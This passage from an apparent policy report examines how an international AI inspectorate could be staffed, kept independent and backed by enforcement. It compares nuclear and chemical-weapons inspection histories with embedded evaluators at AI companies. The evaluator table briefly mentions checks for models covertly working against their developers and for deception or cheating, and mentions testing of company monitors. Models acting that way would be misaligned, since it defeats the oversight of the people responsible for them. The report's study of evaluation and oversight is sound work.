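Higher salaries would raise the total, but more sites could raise it much further. If the average cost per employee were €400,000, the table's total would rise to €171 million, almost exactly the IAEA's regular budget for verification. Monitoring equipment for 2,000 data centres, at the same price per site, would cost €200 million a year, not including visits.

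### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation covers only declared sites. The IAEA's experience in Iraq showed that visiting declared plants more often reveals little about secret ones. To find undeclared sites, an AI inspectorate would also need analysts to compare chip sales, satellite images, electricity use and tips from insiders. There is no natural formula for how many analysts it would need, because nobody knows how many hidden sites exist. The workload would also depend on the quality of the leads, since a good one could save hundreds of visits and a false one could occupy a team for weeks.

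Counting person-days also leaves out differences in skill. Many engineers could learn to check servers against a list, but far fewer people can get a frontier model to show its full ability, or recognise when it is hiding something. If the inspectorate had money for 30 evaluators but could find only ten who were good enough, it could fill the other 20 posts and still miss most of what it was looking for. In its first years it would also have to use some of its best people to train the rest.

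Staffing based on yearly averages can also leave too few evaluators for busy periods. Thirty evaluators make three teams of ten, and each team spends about a month on a model. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released a total of three new models. If the inspectorate had received all three at once, every team would have been busy for about a month, and the next developer would have had to wait or release its model untested.

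Incidents would add to the evaluators' workload. If an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face breach took 20 specialists 60 working days, it would use 1,200 person-days, or four-fifths of the 1,500 that the 30 evaluators have in a quarter. The inspectorate could keep extra staff for emergencies or arrange in advance to borrow them from national institutes, but a serious incident might leave those institutes short of staff as well.

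## Where can the experts come from, and how can they be kept?

The 30 model evaluators in the worked example might be harder to find than the money to pay them. The EU's AI Office has been trying to hire similar people since it opened in 2024. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in September 2025. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are better than they look. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but don't compete with what AI experts can earn.

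Hiring took several months, and some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission requires its staff to be EU citizens and is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this balance was an unspoken political wish, not a formal rule. Even if it is informal, balancing nationalities shrinks an already small pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said many European specialists move to the United States for higher pay or choose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels.

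In September 2025 the office still had no head of its safety unit. It also had no lead scientific adviser, nine months after applications closed, though the Commission has since filled that post. The office had recruited some strong technical staff, including people from Oxford, Google and UK AISI, so some experts will accept lower pay for this work. But at least two of its staff left for AISI that year.

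AISI can pay more than ordinary civil service rates, and for many technical jobs it can hire people of nearly any nationality. Its recruits have included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. AISI also started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and it has no law to enforce. We therefore can't tell how much of its success came from pay rather than its other advantages.

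A worldwide body could recruit beyond Europe, but more governments would want posts for their own citizens. Under the UN Charter, the UN must hire staff mainly for competence and integrity, but should also recruit from as many regions as it can. An AI inspectorate could seek national balance across its whole staff, so that a team of ten evaluators wouldn't have to represent every region.

### The gap in pay

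In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, roughly 4 to 38 times as much. The paper gives no source for either range, but Transformer also reports that technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million.

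Most UN bodies could not close this gap under their present rules, because the UN sets professional salaries by comparison with the best-paid national civil service. An AI inspectorate could have its own pay scale. Paying 30 evaluators €1 million each instead of €200,000 would add €24 million a year, about a fifth of the €123 million budget estimated earlier. Member states could afford this, but they would have to let evaluators earn several times as much as the head of the organisation.

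AISI's example suggests that a body can recruit well without matching industry pay. An inspectorate could also offer work that no single company can, such as testing the models of every leading developer.

### Seven years at the OPCW

Some inspectorates make experts leave even when they want to stay. The OPCW calls itself a "non-career organisation" and normally limits service to seven years. Its member states wanted the limit in order to avoid a permanent bureaucracy, bring in recent technical knowledge and give more countries a turn at filling posts.

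Under the rule, the OPCW loses people who are hard to replace. Many of its early inspectors had learned to handle chemical weapons in national armies or weapons programmes, and fewer people gain that experience now that states have destroyed their declared stockpiles. An inspector who leaves also takes away knowledge of particular sites and how their managers behave during an inspection.

Member states responded by letting the Director-General extend some contracts beyond the limit, mainly for staff who verified the destruction of weapons. In 2013, when the OPCW had to send a mission to Syria quickly, they also let it rehire former inspectors on short contracts. But the limit remained, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still causing a brain drain.

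With a seven-year limit like the OPCW's, a team of 30 evaluators would lose about four people a year. If each replacement needed a year to become fully useful, about four of the 30 would be learning at any time. If evaluators left for industry after three years on average, ten would be learning. An AI inspectorate would gain little by copying the OPCW's limit, since higher pay elsewhere would probably cause enough turnover. It could instead make evaluators spend time away on research every few years, which would keep their skills current while they remained on staff.

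### Four sources of expertise

Besides employing experts permanently, an inspectorate can borrow them from governments (secondment), train a roster of people with other jobs and call them up when needed, or use outside evaluators. The table compares these options in general terms.

| | Skill | Speed | Loyalty | Secrecy | Cost to the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Know the procedures well, but technical knowledge can become dated | Slow to recruit, then always available | Mainly to the body | One set of rules for everyone | High and steady |
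| Seconded staff | Often current | Fast, if governments have people to spare | Divided, since they will return to another employer | May report to their government | Low |
| Trained roster | Current, if they do similar work in their regular jobs | Slow to build, then fast | To the body during a mission | Take what they learn back to another job | Training, then pay for each mission |
| Outside evaluators | Often the best at testing frontier models | Fast, once contracts are in place | Depends on who pays them and grants access | Depends on their contract | From nothing to high fees |

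A roster would suit the occasional large investigation, while permanent staff are more likely to remember what a company said three years ago. An inspectorate set up in a hurry would probably have to borrow people at first, as the UN did in Iraq in 1991.

### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. UNSCOM had to begin within weeks, so it asked governments to lend specialists and keep paying them. More than 1,000 people served on its teams over about eight years, many for a single mission of days or weeks. Teams usually met in Bahrain for a short briefing before flying to Baghdad.

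This gave UNSCOM access to people with rare skills, including some who had worked on their own countries' weapons or on defences against them. Its inspectors supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent.

UNSCOM's biologists also showed what skilled staff can do with ordinary commercial records. They learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Its hospitals could not have needed nearly that much, and Iraq could not account for much of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. A month later Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected, and Iraq then admitted putting the agents into weapons.

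UNSCOM relied on the same governments for both experts and intelligence. The United States flew a spy plane for it, and from 1996 its inspectors used listening equipment to learn how Iraqi security services were hiding evidence. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop for its own purposes. Those security services also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could have helped a government that wanted to bomb or overthrow him. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied that it had spied for any country.

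Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and the reports gave other governments a reason to believe it. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, but the reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. The Security Council replaced it a year later.

### Inspectors on the UN payroll

The new body was the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its staff were UN employees, paid from Iraq's oil revenue, and could not take instructions from governments. Hans Blix, its head, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return.

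UNMOVIC kept a core staff in New York and trained a roster of more than 300 people, who stayed in their usual jobs until it needed them. Its first general course lasted about a month and covered Iraq's weapons programmes, inspection methods, the inspectors' legal rights and Iraqi culture. When Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, UNMOVIC could send trained teams at once, and it soon had about 100 inspectors there.

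| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections in Iraq | 1991 to 1998 | November 2002 to March 2003 |
| Main source of inspectors | Loans from governments | Its own employees and a trained roster |
| Who paid them | Mostly their governments | The UN, from Iraqi oil revenue |
| Preparation | Often a short briefing | A course of about a month |
| Intelligence | Exchanged with governments | Received from governments only |
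| Main findings | Large stocks of chemical weapons, and a hidden biological programme | Missiles that exceeded the permitted range, some empty chemical warheads, and no active weapons programme |

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. An outside panel of missile experts concluded that Iraq's Al-Samoud 2 could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Inspectors had supervised the destruction of about 70 of them before the US-led invasion ended their work. American-led teams that searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles of banned weapons, which supports UNMOVIC's findings.

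UNMOVIC shows that a body can have trained experts ready without keeping them all on its payroll or leaving governments to pay them. Its comparison with UNSCOM does not prove that employed inspectors are better at finding weapons. UNSCOM faced a government that was hiding real weapons, while UNMOVIC had much less to find. UNMOVIC also inherited UNSCOM's records and rehired some of its people. It had nearly three years to train its roster before its first inspection, while UNSCOM had only weeks.

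An AI inspectorate could borrow evaluators from Britain's AISI or its American counterpart, which have some of the best government testers. China would have good reason to ask what those evaluators told the British or American government. If the inspectorate followed UNMOVIC's rules, the evaluators would take unpaid leave from their government jobs, work under contract to the inspectorate, and promise not to report to their governments.

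### Do seconded officials follow instructions from home?

Many secondees seem to adopt the outlook of the organisation they join. Jarle Trondal, a Norwegian political scientist, and two colleagues surveyed and interviewed national officials on loan to the European Commission. They reported in a 2008 article that these officials' behaviour depended mainly on their Commission department and professional expertise, and much less on their home government.

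This is encouraging, but the officials were describing their own loyalties, and someone who secretly reported home would be unlikely to say so. Most also came from EU countries, which are far less suspicious of one another than the United States and China are. In an inspectorate, one disloyal inspector in a hundred could do great damage, so the average loyalty of secondees is a poor guide to how safe it is to admit them to a laboratory.

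Secondment can also give rich countries more influence over an international body. In the 1990s the UN's peacekeeping department relied heavily on military officers that governments lent it for free. Most came from countries that could afford to pay their salaries, and developing countries objected. The General Assembly told the UN to phase out the practice, and it had largely done so by 1999. An AI inspectorate would face the same objection because few countries have frontier AI experts to lend. A common fund could pay secondees' salaries, but it could not increase the number of countries with suitable candidates.

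### Who inspects under arms-control treaties?

The two parties to a bilateral arms-control agreement usually inspect each other. Researchers at a two-day event linked to Uppsala University in April 2026 examined a database of 99 verification mechanisms in arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, say these mechanisms come from 31 agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also count 99 mechanisms but say they come from 33 treaties. Neither group explains the difference, though their main percentages agree.

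| Type of agreement | Mechanisms | The parties inspect each other | An organisation inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two states | 61 | 58 (95%) | 3 (5%) |
| Among more than two states | 38 | 20 (53%) | 18 (47%) |

Of the 18 multilateral cases with an organisation, about ten created a new one through the treaty and the rest used an existing one. Organisations are more common in multilateral agreements partly because mutual inspection becomes unmanageable as membership grows. If 190 states all had to check one another, there would be almost 18,000 pairs. A neutral organisation's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

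Challenge inspections, which one party demands at short notice because it suspects another, are especially hostile. Chennery and colleagues found that organisations carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data but were responsible for only 21% of all mechanisms. If each of the 13 is a separate mechanism, 43% of the organisations' mechanisms allowed challenges, compared with about 5% of those in which states inspected each other.

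The figures describe the provisions in agreements, not how well inspectors worked. States rarely use some of these powers, and no state requested a challenge inspection from the OPCW in its first 25 years. Multilateral treaties also differ from bilateral ones in many other ways, so the pattern does not show that creating an organisation makes states more willing to accept challenges.

The choice of inspectors depends on which states join the agreement. If the United States and China agreed to inspect each other, each would send its own citizens and expect the other to do the same. Neither would need the inspectors to be neutral, but both would worry about what the other's inspectors might steal. In a worldwide agreement, states without inspectors of their own would also have to trust the results, so the body would need staff whom several rival governments considered independent.

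### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its models and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A model's safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't see by questioning the model.

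Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised them "employee-like access". Six days later, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic said it would announce other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

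OpenAI published its terms in stages. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company set out four areas and seven principles on 22 September, including time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on their announcements, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

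| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and plans to test the company's monitors | The first assessment covers only that training run |
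| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Studies models' internal activity during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access does not compare with an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that nobody had set standards for this work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees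 it had not approved in advance.

The programme still gives evaluators far more time than they had after the Hugging Face breach, when three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, at most 18 working days between them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will have about 500 working days, more than twice the 200 that the worked example allows for one model.

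The AI Office is seeking views on good terms for embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027. The experts will discuss what qualifications and access evaluators need, how long they should stay, and when a company may delay or redact their findings. The office also asks whether a regulator should grade evaluators. Public grades could help an international body choose among them, especially when confidentiality agreements hide much of their previous work.

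### Who pays and who decides what to publish?

Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work because it considers the work urgent. It says the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic was also discussing an arrangement in which METR would use its own funds. Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI, though OpenAI is covering its computing costs and providing devices and a workplace.

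A public letter sets stricter conditions. More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, had signed it by 18 September. It says an evaluator should not belong to an AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition because it has had a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on its Claude models. An unfavourable report could put that business at risk even if the evaluation contract were fair.

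An evaluator that refuses company money can still face doubts about its independence. METR takes none from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An evaluator might also hope to be bought by a developer. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

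A company can influence evaluators without paying them, because it can refuse to invite them back. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood said that when they wrote and redacted their Hugging Face report, they were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report, and METR and Redwood edited its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's feedback. They said that apart from the redacted information, the report lost nothing important to their conclusions. An inspectorate with a legal right to return would have less reason to be this cautious.

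In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports and redacted only confidential information.

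The November agreements let evaluators explain how these limits affect their work. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm what an employee told it, so readers will at least know that something is missing. The full Transluce report will also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An international inspectorate could similarly have a small group of cleared specialists from several countries read the secret evidence and tell member states whether it supported the public finding.

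Employees also need protection to speak freely. OpenAI fired three safety employees in the autumn and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever was right, the case could make other employees more cautious. The researchers' letter calls for protection from retaliation, which a law would provide more securely than a company's promise.

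### The next job

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period, during which former staff are barred from working for any company they inspected. OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors include such periods. The AI Office plans to discuss them, along with rotating evaluators to a different company before they become too close to the one they are evaluating.

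Both measures make recruitment harder. Few engineers will accept a fifth of their market salary and then a year without work. The inspectorate could keep paying them during that year, but for someone who had served three years, this would raise the salary cost per year worked by a third. Rotation wastes some of the time evaluators have spent learning a company's systems. Barring former staff only from companies they had recently investigated would cost less, but with so few leading developers, it could still rule out most of the best jobs.

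An inspectorate also shouldn't exclude everyone who has worked in industry, because these people may know where a company would hide a problem. It could ask recruits to sell their shares in AI companies, and keep recruits off work involving their former employer for a few years. Those shares can be worth a great deal, so the inspectorate might have to let some recruits put theirs in a trust they don't control instead of selling.

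### Spies and model secrets

AI companies worry that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and forbidding anyone to be embedded at two companies at once. Observers could prevent theft, but they would also learn what the evaluators suspected, and other employees might say less in front of them. As a compromise, observers could watch how evaluators use sensitive files but stay out of interviews.

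OpenAI also requires Transluce's staff to work on site, using devices that OpenAI supplies. This makes it harder to remove data, but OpenAI could in principle monitor the devices. The AI Office can make a provider switch off its logging, which would be a useful safeguard here.

Companies and states also want a say in who enters. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work there and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones treats such approval as evidence that the evaluators aren't independent. But the IAEA also lets states object to individual inspectors, partly because states reasonably fear admitting spies.

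A host may use its veto to keep out the most skilled inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several experienced IAEA inspectors who specialised in uranium enrichment. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of its most experienced group there. Iran had a legal right to refuse them, and the agency could only protest. An AI agreement could limit the number of refusals, require a reason for each one, and treat repeated refusals as non-compliance. The inspectorate would also need several people with each rare skill, so that a host could not disable a team by excluding one person.

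A veto will not keep out a spy whom nobody suspects, so an inspectorate would also have to limit what each person could take. It could keep model weights on the developer's computers, give staff only the files they need, and require two people from different countries to be present whenever anyone opens the most sensitive files. If a secret leaked, the host country might find it hard to prosecute the person responsible, because officials of international organisations usually have immunity for their official acts, and the head of the organisation decides whether to waive it. States would probably want the agreement to specify when the head must waive immunity and who would investigate a leak.

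## What turns a technical finding into a consequence?

Even an inspectorate with excellent staff can usually only report what it finds. At the IAEA, inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, Article XII.C of the agency's statute says the Board "shall report" this to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off the agency's technical assistance to the state. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, which takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States.

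A case can stall at any of these stages. Inspectors may not get enough access to reach a conclusion. Board members may dispute the evidence, especially if it came from a rival's intelligence service. They can also delay, because "shall report" has no deadline. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three times that the Board put off reporting Iran after finding it in breach. If a case reaches the Security Council, a permanent member can block action, and governments may fail to apply any sanctions the Council agrees.

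### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, more than six years after it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May it declared its nuclear material to the IAEA and said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990.

The agency's analysts could test this claim with chemistry. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and separating the plutonium removes any americium already in it. The amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several operations over about three years. The stored waste also didn't match the declared plutonium, so North Korea must have had some undeclared plutonium. A few kilograms would be enough for a bomb, and in 1993 the IAEA said it did not know whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

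The agency asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection under the power the Board had reaffirmed the year before. Later that month, American officials showed the Board satellite photographs of the sites. North Korea could dismiss the photographs as the work of an enemy, but the samples were harder to dismiss that way because it had let the agency's own inspectors take them.

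On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance, by 28 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions, and referred the case to the Security Council. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), on 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply. The Council imposed no sanctions. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty but continued to restrict inspections.

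North Korea also claimed that the whole dispute was political. One of its ministers told the International Atomic Energy Agency so in September 1993, according to a letter in United Nations records. The agency refused to let progress in North Korea's talks with the United States determine what its inspectors could do, but it could not force its way in.

The agency then lost evidence it could not replace. It wanted to measure selected fuel rods when North Korea unloaded its reactor, to find out whether they were the original fuel. If they were not, North Korea could have taken plutonium from an earlier load. North Korea began unloading in May 1994 without the agency's measures in place. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) says the agency offered three workable ways to preserve the evidence, and North Korea accepted none.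 By early June the chance to preserve it was gone. The Board suspended all non-medical assistance to North Korea on 10 June, and the country left the IAEA three days later.

The United States was seeking sanctions and considering a military strike when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that month. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and new reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze until December 2002, when North Korea cut the seals and ordered the inspectors to leave. It first tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

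The IAEA's chemical analysis made it hard to deny that North Korea's 1992 declaration was false, but the main consequence was a deal negotiated by the United States. The deal stopped plutonium production at the known plants for eight years. It did not give the IAEA what the agency had originally asked for, and the agency never managed to verify the declaration.

### Iran, 2003 to 2026

In 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had carried out secret nuclear work. Its Board did not find Iran in breach until September 2005, more than two years later, according to Kerr in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The Board has since sent the case to the Security Council twice.

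| | February 2006 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the Board's finding of non-compliance | About 4 months | About 15 months |
| Board vote to report Iran | 27 for, 3 against, 5 abstentions | 23 for, 3 against, 8 abstentions |
| Russia and China | For | Against |
| First response at the Security Council | Binding demands, then sanctions from 23 December | A briefing on 27 October |
| Iran's response | Ended voluntary cooperation with inspectors | Kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |

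Russia and China had abstained in September 2005. Kerr reports that they voted for the referral after Western governments agreed that the Council would wait until March to decide whether to act. The Council tightened its sanctions over the next four years, but Iran went from testing small groups of centrifuges in early 2006 to having about 19,000 installed in 2013. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) credits the sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

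That deal limited Iran's enrichment and gave the IAEA more to monitor, including uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Instruments measured enrichment levels continuously. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, the dispute went to a commission of the eight parties, and the whole process could last at most 24 days. Five votes were enough to decide, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access by voting together.

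The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018. Wasil writes that the Trump administration thought Iran had received too much for what it gave up. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and stopped the additional monitoring in February 2021.

The 2015 deal with Iran also had an unusual way of restoring sanctions, known as "snapback". If any other party complained that Iran had seriously broken its promises, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop them from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council* records that several states, including Russia, rejected the result as invalid.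 States that reject it may still refuse to apply the sanctions.

The agency may also have lost access because of the sanctions. Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on how inspectors could return after that summer's war. According to Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution*, the agreement stalled after the three European governments triggered snapback.

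The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025 because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* says the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but inspectors have not been able to check.

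A second war began in February 2026, and by November inspectors still had access only to the Bushehr power plant. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, says in the Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* that remote monitoring has shown no attempt to repair the bombed plants, but "nothing replaces access". On 15 November, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits to these plants until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions had been met. He also suspected that the inspections were meant to show how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

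The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says new Security Council action is unlikely because Russia and China opposed the referral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility". The IAEA's methods had not deteriorated since 2006, but the great powers' positions had changed. The earlier deal had also failed and two wars had taken place, among other changes, so a comparison with 2006 can't show how Russia and China would have voted if nobody had bombed Iran.

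### Syria, 2013 to 2025

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 27 September the Security Council made the plan binding.

The first OPCW inspectors reached Damascus four days later, during a civil war. By 31 October they had visited 21 of the 23 declared sites, and Syria had destroyed its equipment for making and filling chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country on 23 June 2014. An American ship, the Cape Ray, neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea by mid-August, and commercial plants in several countries destroyed most of the rest.

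Few organisations could have done this so quickly. But the inspectors entered Syria because of a military threat and Russia's agreement, and they could supervise the destruction of only what Syria had declared. OPCW specialists soon found traces of undeclared chemicals, and chemical attacks continued.

In 2015 the Security Council created a joint team with the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several, including a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed about 90 people. Russia disputed the team's methods and vetoed its renewal later that year.

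Other governments then turned to a body where Russia had no veto, the conference of the convention's member states. In June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify attackers in Syria. Such decisions need a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. In April 2020 the OPCW's new team concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons three times in March 2017. A year later the conference suspended a member's rights for the first time, voting 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to bar Syria from voting and holding office in the organisation.

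This was a mild penalty for killing people with sarin. Wasil notes that Russia's support for Syria prevented tougher measures in the Security Council. Other governments could still use the OPCW's official finding in sanctions and prosecutions.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities let inspectors return in March 2025 and took them to places that Assad's government had never declared. The OPCW said more than 100 sites might have been connected with the old chemical weapons programme, several times the number Syria had declared. Inspectors gained access to those places because of a rebellion, not because of the OPCW's penalty. But because the organisation had spent a decade recording gaps in Syria's declaration, its staff already had questions to pursue and places to visit.

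### Why has no state demanded a challenge inspection?

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The host gets as little as 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No state is publicly known to have requested such an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

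The state that demands an inspection bears most of the political risk. It must accuse another government and give its reasons, which may reveal what its spies know. The host can't refuse entry, but it can cover equipment and restrict access to sensitive rooms. Inspectors may also wait more than four days between reaching the country and entering the site. If they find nothing, a guilty host can claim that they have cleared it. The accuser may face charges of abusing the procedure, and the host can retaliate by demanding an inspection of its own.

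States also have less confrontational options than a challenge inspection. They can ask for an explanation or invite the OPCW to help investigate an attack on their own territory, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning in 2018. When the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, it imposed sanctions but did not demand a challenge inspection of Russia. The longer states go without requesting a challenge inspection, the more dramatic the first request would be. The procedure may still deter some violations, but states have avoided it for decades, so a potential violator has little reason to fear it.

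An AI agreement could instead list events that would automatically trigger a visit, such as a broken seal, a camera failure, or electricity use well above what an operator's declared work required. No government would have to make an accusation or reveal a source, and a visit would not imply guilt.

The parties would need technical staff to choose the triggers, since a sensitive trigger would produce many false alarms. If inspectors compared the power use of each of the 200 data centres in the earlier example with its declarations every month, and 1% of honest readings triggered a visit, there would be 24 unnecessary visits a year. At the earlier rate of 12 person-days per visit, these would take 288 person-days, or the work of about three inspectors. At 5%, there would be 120 unnecessary visits, enough to occupy about 14 inspectors.

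Automatic triggers would work only at sites the body already monitored, so they could not replace accusations about hidden sites. An operator who knew the threshold could also stay just below it. The body could keep some thresholds secret or add random visits, but parties that don't know a threshold may suspect that someone has changed it to target them.

### American audit inspectors in Hong Kong

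The United States used a market sanction to win access to audit papers after China had refused it for more than a decade. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. It examines their working papers to see whether the auditors collected enough evidence to support their opinions. China barred auditors from handing over these papers without official approval, citing sovereignty and state secrets.

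In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required American regulators to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB announced that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. This announcement started the three-year period for roughly 200 companies. Congress was considering reducing the period to two years, and later did so.

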